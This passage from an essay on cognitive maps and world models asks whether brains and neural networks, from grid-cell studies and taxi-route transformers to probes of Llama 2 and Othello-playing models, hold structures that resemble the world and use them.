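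A brain scanner can't detect individual grid cells, since it measures changes in blood oxygen across large groups of neurons. But the firing fields of a grid cell form triangles, so the pattern looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. If many grid cells share an orientation φ, the signal should rise and fall with the direction of movement θ roughly as

cos [6(θ − φ)].

If φ is 10 degrees, for example, the signal peaks when someone moves at 10, 70 or 130 degrees and is lowest at 40 or 100 degrees. In the bird experiment, the direction depends on how fast the legs grow compared with the neck. Constantinescu and colleagues found the expected pattern in much the same brain regions as when people navigate physical space, and it was still there more than a week later.

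Seongmin Park and colleagues (2021) reported a similar signal when people made inferences about a social hierarchy in which individuals ranked differently in competence and popularity. The vowel study, however, found no such signal as people heard one vowel change into another.

*Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* points out two limits of this research. Evidence for grid-like codes in higher cortical areas comes only from human brain scans, which don't measure the firing of neurons. The tasks also use very few features, so we don't know whether the brain organizes richer knowledge in the same way. Someone who has spent hours learning about birds that differ in exactly two features may well form a two-dimensional map of them, but few of our ideas about real birds involve only two features.

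Two recent studies also raise doubts about whether people use the grid-like code. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025), people learned a task and then had to apply what they knew after the experimenters rotated its layout. The code in the parietal cortex also rotated, but only after people had adjusted their behaviour, so it can't have produced the initial adjustment, though it might have supported later performance.

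In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) studied emotions, which psychologists often arrange by how pleasant and intense they are. People in a scanner followed paths through this space as faces changed expression or phrases appeared in sequence. A region at the front of the brain showed the same six-fold pattern whether people saw faces or phrases, and the pattern didn't depend on their behaviour. A different signal in the same region reflected distances between emotions and predicted people's judgements on each trial. By Shea's standard, the distance signal is therefore the better candidate for an exploited resemblance, although a signal that predicts a judgement need not have caused it.

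### From places to causes

A rat's location is a hidden cause for its hippocampus, which receives only nerve signals. Yet hippocampal activity comes to match the layout of the arena well enough for researchers to work out from it where the rat is. They can do this because they have watched the rat and know which cells fire where. The rat has no such record, so it can use the match only if the connections among its cells lead it to behave appropriately. The recordings make this plausible for familiar spaces and for animals that can explore them.

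But a map of places is not yet a generative model. The relations in Gładziejewski's account run from causes to effects, as when a tiger produces a roar. Spatial relations like distance have no such direction. If the gate is next to the trough, the trough is also next to the gate, and the layout stays the same whether or not the rat is looking. Co-activation between place cells could therefore match distances perfectly without containing any information about what causes what.

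The hippocampal evidence also doesn't depend on predictive processing. O'Keefe and Nadel proposed their map decades before Gładziejewski connected maps with prediction error, and the sequences that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded would be just as useful to a brain that learned in some other way. Finding a map in one region also doesn't show how the rest of the brain works. The visual cortex might consist mostly of detectors that send information to the hippocampus.

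To support the larger claim, researchers would need to find states that stand for causes, such as tigers, and states that stand for effects, such as roars, and then change the connection between them. If they weaken that connection, an animal with a generative model should expect fewer roars from tigers but still recognize both.

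## Artificial networks trained on movement and routes

Researchers can change any connection in an artificial network, whereas they can't easily change how one place cell affects another in a living animal. Because they built the network's world, they also know it exactly and can measure how closely the network resembles it. But these networks are small, and their worlds are much simpler than a barn. Experiments on such networks can show when learning to predict produces a map, but not whether brains or large language models have acquired one in the same way.

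### Keeping track of position

An animal in the dark can work out where it is by adding up its own movements. If it goes 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, it is 5 metres from where it started. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to do this. The network was recurrent, meaning its activity at one moment affects its activity at the next. It received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's coordinates.

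After training, some units were active at several locations that formed a regular lattice, like those of a grid cell. Others were active along a wall, and these developed first, as border cells do in young rats. The grid-like units appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the network and penalized high activity, a penalty that roughly corresponds to the energy a brain uses when its neurons fire. The lattice also depended on the shape of the arena. It was rectangular in a square arena, whereas the lattices of real grid cells are often triangular even in square arenas.

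In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) obtained triangular lattices in a square arena. They trained their network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of giving coordinates. In the layer they examined, 129 of 512 units (25.2%) resembled grid cells. No units did when training lacked a constraint, such as randomly silencing half of the layer's units at each step.

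Banino and colleagues then made a similar network part of an agent that learned to find a goal. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the grid layer's activity, which it could later compare with the layer's current activity. When the researchers replaced the stored pattern with one from another location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, although the goal wasn't there. An agent that relied on a list of moves would need an entry for every pair of starting point and goal, so this one seems more likely to have compared the two patterns. The agent also took newly opened shortcuts in a straightened version of Tolman's sunburst maze.

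These results suggested that learning to track position naturally produces grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. Most could track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one grid-like unit.

Whether the networks developed triangular grids depended on the form of the output they were trained to produce. Networks trained to give coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grids, and neither did networks trained to produce a simple bump of activity around each of many preferred places. Grids appeared when each bump had a surrounding dip of a particular shape, and the width of the bump determined the grid's spacing. Real place cells have no such dip, and their firing fields vary in size and number. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the targets in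 the same way, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

Tracking position may still help align the grids. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), networks that only have to encode position efficiently can develop triangular lattices, but the lattices point in different directions. They line up when the networks must also track position from movement. These networks usually develop only one set of grids, with a single spacing, whereas a rat has several sets with different spacings.

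The critique affects inferences about rats more than inferences about maps. A network with no grid-like units can still have inner states whose relations match those among places in the arena, so it can resemble the arena without resembling a rat's brain. But none of these networks had to discover position for itself, because its trainers supplied the correct position throughout training. A secluded system never gets that information, so we need a network that predicts only its own input.

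### Separating the layout from the sights

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, present such a network, which takes half its name from Tolman and half from the memory researcher Howard Eichenbaum. It receives a series of movements and observations, and has to predict the next observation. It does so by keeping the way places are connected separate from what is at each place:

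1. One part of the network, modelled on the entorhinal cortex, holds a code for the current position. Each kind of movement has its own learned rule for changing this code.
2. At each place, the network combines the position code with what it observes and stores the combination in a fast memory, modelled on the hippocampus.
3. When it moves, it updates the code and recalls the observation that it stored with the new code. This is its prediction.
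4. It then receives the actual observation, and training adjusts the rules to make future errors smaller.

Someone walking round a block in an unfamiliar town starts at a bakery, then goes east to a church, south to a pond and west to a school. If she now turns north, she will expect to reach the bakery, although she has never walked that street. The network makes the same prediction if its rules for the four movements cancel out, so that its position code returns to its starting value.

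It can learn such rules because it trains in many towns with the same kind of layout but different buildings, so only the rules, not its memories of a particular town, are useful in the next one. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* describes the same ability in social hierarchies. If Ann ranks above Bea and Bea above Cal, the network can infer that Ann ranks above Cal without having seen the two together.

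This network is closer to Gładziejewski's account than a set of place cells is, because position works as a hidden cause. The network never receives its position as input, but uses it to predict what it will observe. Its rules also match relations in the town, and its predictions succeed because of this match. However, the researchers helped the network considerably by labelling the movements, building in the separation between layout and sights, and choosing worlds that shared a structure. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* accordingly describes the model as one for multiple tasks with common transition structures.

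### What the link to transformers means

Most language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to retrieve information from earlier in a sequence. Each item in the sequence has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the information to retrieve. The current item produces a query. The network compares the query with every key and takes an average of the values, in which closer matches count for more. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the match scores, the weight of item i is

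exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) showed that this is closely related to how the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine recalls an observation. The position code for the current place is the query, the codes for earlier places are the keys, and the observations are the values. On the walk round the block, if the code after the last turn scores 4 against the bakery's code and 1 against each of the other three (invented numbers), the bakery gets a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3e), or about 0.87. The network therefore mostly recalls the bakery.

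To get this result, the researchers had to change the transformer. An ordinary transformer encodes each item's place in the sequence, such as fifth. In the modified one, the position code changes with each movement, so the fifth stop can have the same code as the first. With this change, the transformer developed spatial representations like those in the brain.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens say explicitly that they do not infer a close relationship from this similarity. They claim a mathematical relationship between transformers and certain models of the hippocampus. Whether the hippocampus works as those models describe is a separate question. The relationship also doesn't imply that a language model contains a map. Attention works the same way whatever the keys and values encode, so a transformer could use it to recall the bakery or to find the last noun.

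### Legal turns and an impossible city

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the next token in routes through Manhattan, with no other data or task. The researchers computed the routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each sequence gave the starting intersection, the destination and then a series of directions such as "north" and "east". Some networks were trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed, and some on random walks.

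The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal, meaning there was a street in the predicted direction. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each network's activity more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues explain why legal moves are weak evidence. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may also differ only in what they allow many moves later, so the researchers compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both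 routes. The random-walk network did so in only half the cases, and the other two networks did much worse.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have had to pass over other streets. Random errors could not easily explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the map reconstructed from them stayed much closer to the real one.

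Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With no detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips legally. That fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks did much better, but it completed only 51% when they replaced 75% of its turns.

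Tolman's rats coped with a blocked path, but they had already learned the route they switched to, so their success doesn't show that they had a map and these networks did not. The network trained on shortest routes had never received a sequence with a wrong turn, so a detour gave it an unfamiliar kind of input as well as a new problem. A network that fails a test of navigation may still have a map, as may a rat that misses the shortcut in the sunburst maze.

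### The right map and the wrong position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. Each intersection corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a single unit.

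They also showed that the network uses this information. In one test, they edited its activity to replace the code for the taxi's actual intersection with the code for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from that second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used the codes of random intersections.

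This test alone doesn't distinguish a map from a list of moves for each intersection and destination. In a more informative test, the researchers inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a direction and checked which intersection's code grew the most. For 76.6% of streets it was the correct next intersection, and for 93.3% the correct one was among the top five. So the network's states lead to one another in much the same pattern as the intersections do, which is what Facchin means by a structural simulation. The network also depends on these states to keep track of the taxi. Erasing its codes for past positions made the current intersection harder to read, but erasing the past moves did not.

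Another part of the network's activity works like a compass that points to the destination. When the researchers turned the compass, the taxi went in the new direction. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves that implied an impossible city to the network's mistakes about its position. Its codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and the signal for the current intersection weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination. The code for another intersection can then take over, and the network predicts a turn that would be legal at that one. The network almost literally matches Gładziejewski's example of someone who has a perfect map of New York but is wrong about where she is.

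The explanation also accounts for the failed comparisons between routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activity gave the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout a ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The improvement was partial, but it shows the map was still usable when the network went wrong.

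When the network confuses two intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, because intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar codes. This is another reason not to judge a map by legal moves alone. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake of concluding from a successful probe that a network's model of the world is sound. Beckmann and colleagues avoid this mistake by changing the codes as well as reading them, but they don't do this for everything they find. Latitude and longitude are also easy to read from the codes, but the researchers don't show that the network uses them in that form.

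### What the training has to supply

The favourable result applies to a network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a network of the same size trained on the altered shortest routes, and only 17.1% of intersections met their standard. Both networks learned to predict the next token in routes through the same city, but the random-walk network had about three times as much data, so the kind of route may not explain the whole difference. It would plausibly matter, though, because a driver who always takes a good route never finds out what happens after a bad turn. The simulated bacteria that explored at random also learned more accurate models than those that only pursued their goal.

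The amount and aim of training matter too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the taxi experiment but went through the data six times, because they found that the original study's single pass was generally not enough for performance to settle. They also found that adding layers helped a great deal. Their method trains a network to predict its next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, a probe recovered 94.8% of the tested street connections from the one trained with this method and 81.9% from the other. The difference makes sense, since the next position depends on which street leads where.

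### Predicting orbits without the force law

A network may also predict well by learning a different structure from the one researchers are looking for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

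In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it further to predict forces, then having a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. A comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and positions yielded Newton's law every time.

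In other tests, on simple lines of positions and the board game Othello, networks tended to treat states as alike if they allowed the same next moves. On a line of five positions, the middle three all allow a step left or right, so a network that only has to avoid illegal moves could ignore the differences between them. The taxi network groups similar intersections but still distinguishes them, so such grouping can exist alongside an accurate map.

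In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found why the orbit network had failed and how to change the result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 slices and given each slice its own token. The tokens didn't indicate which slices were neighbours, and the network learned their order only roughly. It could hardly work out a force that depends on distance without an accurate representation of distance. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits and gave their networks positions as ordinary numbers. They also added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

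What the networks then learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from a network's activity, and the force less well. With only two, the force was almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. The mathematics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

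Two positions therefore show where the planet would go if nothing pulled on it, and the network has to add the effect of the force. With many positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained the orbits.

Both networks have structure that matches something real, so a failure to find Newton's law doesn't show that a network has learned nothing about orbits. But training for prediction alone didn't favour learning the forces that produce the orbits. The networks that could use more positions predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network would do better in unfamiliar situations if it had learned the forces, but they didn't test this. They also read the forces from the network's activity but didn't change the encoded values to see whether the network uses them. If it does,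 halving the encoded force should make the predicted orbit bend less.

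## World structure read out of text-trained models

The taxi network's input came straight from the street plan, because every token was a turn a driver could take. A text-trained model gets evidence about Aston or Burley only from what people choose to write about them. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that text alone is not enough for a system to learn what words mean.

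### The octopus on the cable

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never visited the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its answers may be convincing, but when the islander mentions a coconut, the octopus has no way to connect the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the signals themselves) "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

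Their topic was whether such a system understands language, but Williams notes that the same worry applies to what its inner states represent. The story is most persuasive if a state can be about coconuts only through a causal or informational link to them. Resemblance might offer another way, as the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, whom Williams cites, argued in 2022 and 2023. If the structure a system learns from text has the same shape as part of the world, the shape itself can show which word goes with which thing.

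Suppose the octopus has arranged three inner points for the names "Aston", "Burley" and "Colby", with the distances between them in the ratio 10:25:30. A map shows three unlabelled dots with distances in the same ratio. There are six ways to pair the names with the dots, and only one fits. If the three distances were equal, all six would fit. Engineers have matched the word patterns of two languages in much the same way, which let them translate between the languages without a dictionary.

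The octopus has no map, though, and anyone who matches the names to the dots already has access to the towns. Søgaard's reply shows that text could contain enough information to single out the right towns, but not that the octopus's own states are about them. The reply also depends on the factual claim that structures learned from text share the world's structure.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey other replies to Bender and Koller. Some philosophers hold that a name refers to a town through a chain of uses that goes back to the town's naming, so a model that learned the name from people's writing could use it to refer to the town. This may be right about the words a model produces, but it doesn't explain what the model's inner states are about. Others hold, much as Kiefer and Hohwy do, that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts.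 They add that text is a rich source of evidence about such roles.

### How a probe and a similarity analysis work

To build a probe, researchers run many place names through a network and record the activity for each as a list of numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. They then look for weights that make

b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

as close as possible to each place's latitude. The usual method minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from memorizing individual places. The researchers then test the probe on names they didn't use to fit it.

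The score is usually R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared distances from their average. Suppose three test towns lie at latitudes 40, 50 and 60, and the probe gives 42, 50 and 57. The squared errors add up to 13 and the squared distances add up to 200, so R² is 1 − 13/200, or about 0.94. A probe that always gave the average would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

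A similarity analysis, which needs no probe, ranks pairs of items by how similar they are inside the network and by how similar they are in the world, then checks whether the two rankings agree. One measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons between pairs that come out in the same order in both rankings minus the share that come out in the opposite order. The differences between the three activity levels 2, 5 and 14 have the same order as the distances between the towns, so τ is 1. If the third level drops to 3, the differences become 3, 2 and 1, which reverses the order of the distances, and τ falls to −1.

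Both methods limit the freedom that made Newman's problem so serious. The similarity analysis fixes the pairing and the relation in advance, and a probe has to work on places that weren't used to fit it, so a good score is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Words, colours, places and dates

Williams describes an example from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found structure of this kind in a small recurrent language model. They took the model's list of numbers for "king", subtracted the list for "man", added the list for "woman", and got roughly the list for "queen". In an invented example with two numbers per word, "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 4), "king" is (6, 2) and "queen" is (6.2, 4.9). The same calculation gives (6, 5), which is close to "queen", because the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

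Colours provide a clearer standard outside language. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev, Søgaard and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of colour words with a three-dimensional colour space, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They placed the words in this space using a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. They then put the words into simple sentences such as "I have a red skirt", ran these through three language models, and averaged the activity for each word.

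The match is real, but the similarity scores are modest. For the 18 most common colour words, the best layer of the model BERT reached a τ of 0.24, so about 62% of comparisons came out in the right order. The highest score for any model was 0.33. Probes did better. Abdou and colleagues measured how much of the variation in colour a probe explained, then subtracted what it explained after they shuffled the colours at random. BERT's best result on this measure was 0.76.

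Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world. They used existing models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families and trained only the probes, so the structure they found came from ordinary training on text, not from special training in geography. Williams mistakenly writes that they trained language models on text about places and dates. The table shows R² for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

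| What the probe had to predict | Names | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
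| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the activations encode the information roughly linearly. Asking the model for a place's location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name clearly worsened the results.

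Models can represent world structure along curves and curved surfaces as well as straight directions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits such curves and surfaces to the activity of Llama 2, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on release dates and American places. A curve can preserve the order of the years even if no single direction does so neatly.

### What the probe may have added

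Gurnee and Tegmark saw that their map might come partly from the probe. Suppose a network has one unit that is active for French places, another that is active for Norwegian ones, and no other information about location. A probe can give the first unit a weight of 46 and the second a weight of 65, which places everything in France at latitude 46 and everything in Norway at 65. The network only sorts places by country. The information that Norway is north of France is in the probe's weights, which it learned from the researchers' data.

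Such a probe could score extremely well. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that assigning each place the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than those for any of the Llama 2 models, so a probe could score highly even if the network contained no map.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out when they fitted the probes. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 in the largest model. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned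 something about location beyond a list of countries.

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents, and probes on every system then did worse than always guessing the average position. This test may be too hard, since a probe fitted without any American places has to extrapolate a very long way to locate one. Longitude is also awkward to predict, because neighbouring islands on either side of the 180-degree line have longitudes almost 360 degrees apart. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* instead trains probes on Llama 2 to predict a landmark's position on a globe, using three coordinates. The experimenter chooses whether to use latitude and longitude or positions on a globe, and a good score with either doesn't show that the network itself uses it.

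Barenholtz ran a better test by subtracting from the network's activity everything that a place's country could predict. A new probe could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in the smallest Llama 2 model. So the activity contains some information about location beyond the country, but much less than the score of 0.88 suggests.

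A structure may be present in the network without doing anything there, like the levels left over in the second delivery robot. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe can't rule this out.

### Structure that the text already had

The other difficulty is that the network may have inherited the structure from patterns in how people use words. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the rough relative locations of cities from statistics about which words occur together. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities in the same passages, so cities with similar patterns of use tend to be close together. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that early studies of this kind covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

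Barenholtz therefore ran the comparison on the same places and historical figures. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers summarizing which words tend to appear near it. For a name with several words, he averaged the lists. No network processed the names, yet probes on these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Many words each contributed a little to the predictions. For example, the vectors of place names were closer to those of British spellings such as "centred" for places farther east, and closer to that of "dengue" for places farther south.

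Averaged word vectors can't distinguish between two people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 for location, level with one of the Pythia models, and 0.80 for year of death, level with the smallest Llama 2 model. That Llama model still did better on location, with a typical error of 758 kilometres against 2,448. The comparison favours the static vectors in one way, because each is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama has to identify them from the name. In the colour study, static vectors similarly scored a τ of 0.23, almost the same as BERT in the simple sentences.

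Leaving out the obvious words doesn't remove the problem, because a story about grief contains many words that go with grief even if "grief" isn't one of them. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions without naming the emotion, and found that the model's activity predicted what the characters felt. Barenholtz took similar stories about twelve emotions, averaged the static vectors of the words in each, and identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

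Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such structure comes from. They treat the time of year as a hidden variable that makes some words more common and others less. A simplified case with only two seasons shows the effect. Suppose "ski" and "December" both occur at 1.8 times their average rate in winter and 0.2 times in summer, while "beach" does the opposite. Apart from the season, the words have nothing to do with each other. Compared with what we would expect if they were independent, "ski" and "December" then occur together

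(1.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2 = 1.64 times as often,

and "beach" and "December" occur together

(1.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8) / 2 = 0.36 times as often.

Anyone who had only the counts could work out which words belong to the same season.

How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that if it depends only on this distance, word vectors learned from the co-occurrence counts arrange the months in a circle. The two largest components for month number m are proportional to cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m). By the same reasoning, historical years should form a rippled curve, and the vectors for places should vary smoothly across a map. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors and in large language models.

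They then deleted every count of two months occurring together, and the circle still appeared. December and January were no longer directly connected, but both still occurred with "ski". Unrelated words such as "seventeen" couldn't restore the circle.

### The world, the text or both?

The structure can be about the world even though the model inherits it from text. The season is a hidden cause of the words, and the words have their pattern because of it. A brain's states also inherit their structure from something nearer than the world, the signals in its nerves, and few people conclude that brains represent only nerve signals. If inheritance were enough to make text the target, the same argument would make the auditory nerve the target of the vole's state H.

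Some evidence suggests that the networks' structure matches text more closely than it matches the world. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words matched the colour space less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases, as "red" does in "red tape", and better if they often served as adjectives. Where usage departs from how colours look, the network's structure seems to follow usage. Fiction raises the same issue. In a study that Gurnee and Tegmark cite, Louwerse and Nick Benesh (2012) found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial layout of Middle-earth. A network could learn that layout as it learns the layout of France, but there is no Middle-earth for the structure to resemble.

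To separate the two targets, Barenholtz proposes testing items whose location differs from what their names and usual neighbours suggest. Paris, Texas, would be an example. If a model places it in Texas, it has gone beyond the associations of the word "Paris", but it may still have learned the location from what people write about the town.

The case is harder when the writers are wrong. Suppose nearly every guidebook places Colby next to Aston, and a model's point for Colby ends up next to its point for Aston. We could say that the model misrepresents the towns, or that it correctly represents what people write about them. A probe would give the same reading either way. Which description is right depends on the system's task, as with the delivery robot and the bus fares.

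Millière and Buckner also require that a system use the information in a state and that the state have the function of carrying that information. A probe cannot test either requirement. They consider it controversial whether language models exploit structural correspondences with the real world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* draws on theories that derive content from function to argue that the inner states of language models can be about the world.

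Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, doubts that a network has just one kind of representation. Some representations may be arbitrary labels, such as the numbers that stand for tokens, while others may be arranged in an order that mirrors something, as the years are along a curve. Like Shea, Mallory holds that the relations in such an arrangement represent relations in the world only if the system uses them, and proposes that attention allows a language model to use them.

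Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model separately, so the thousands of points on their map never existed at the same time. In Facchin's terms, they found a structural space rather than a structural map. When a sentence names several towns, attention could compare their patterns, but it first transforms each pattern with learned weights, so the comparison need not reflect the distance an experimenter measures.

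Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, applies philosophers' accounts of scientific models to language models. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers have defined, and doesn't directly represent the world or the structure of a language. People mostly use it to produce made-up members of that class, so talking to a chatbot means taking part in a fiction.

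Ruyant's proposal is about what the whole model represents for the people who build and use it, and it leaves open what the model's parts are about. If an appropriate answer to a question about the road from Aston to Burley has to give the right distance, then a good model of appropriate answers could contain a part that stands for the towns. Similarly, a street plan of Aston would help a forger write convincing letters from the town.

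## Interventions that test whether the structure is used

The engineer in Aston could tell her two delivery robots apart only by changing an activity level and watching where each robot drove. Similarly, researchers can replace some of a language model's numbers partway through a calculation and compare the resulting output with the original. Williams uses Shea's definition of an exploited resemblance to work out what such an experiment must show before we can say that a model represents the world structurally.

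Williams asks whether later processing is causally sensitive to the relations among the model's inner states, and whether the model's success depends on how closely those relations match relations in the target.

Many well-known experiments don't test whether a model uses relations between its internal states. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that became strongest when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even when someone asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. The pattern clearly affects the output, but stimulating a frog's bug detector would presumably affect the frog's behavior too, without showing that the frog uses relations between its internal states.

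### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of the squares played. The network never received a picture of the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well (0.02%) after training on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't simply have memorized games.

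A probe classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activity until the probe classified one square differently. They repeated the edit in each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors the legal moves missing from these predictions and the illegal moves among them. Across 1,000 positions, editing the activity reduced the average number of errors, measured against the edited board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have led to the edited board, the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

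Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to make the edit. The network encodes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white. Knowing this, they could change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activity in each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

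These experiments go further than stimulating a detector. Whether a move is legal depends on several squares in a line, so after an edit the network has to combine the new state of one square with the old states of others in a way that fits the layout of the board. But the researchers changed only what was on the squares, not which squares the network treats as neighbours. Changing the neighbours would be like cutting the link between the beam and the grain in the rat's barn. Li and colleagues noticed that the probe's directions for the 64 squares formed a rough grid, but they left this for future study.

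Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to have more than one way to reach an answer. A model could therefore use a structure and still do well after someone removed it.

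### One step from country to capital

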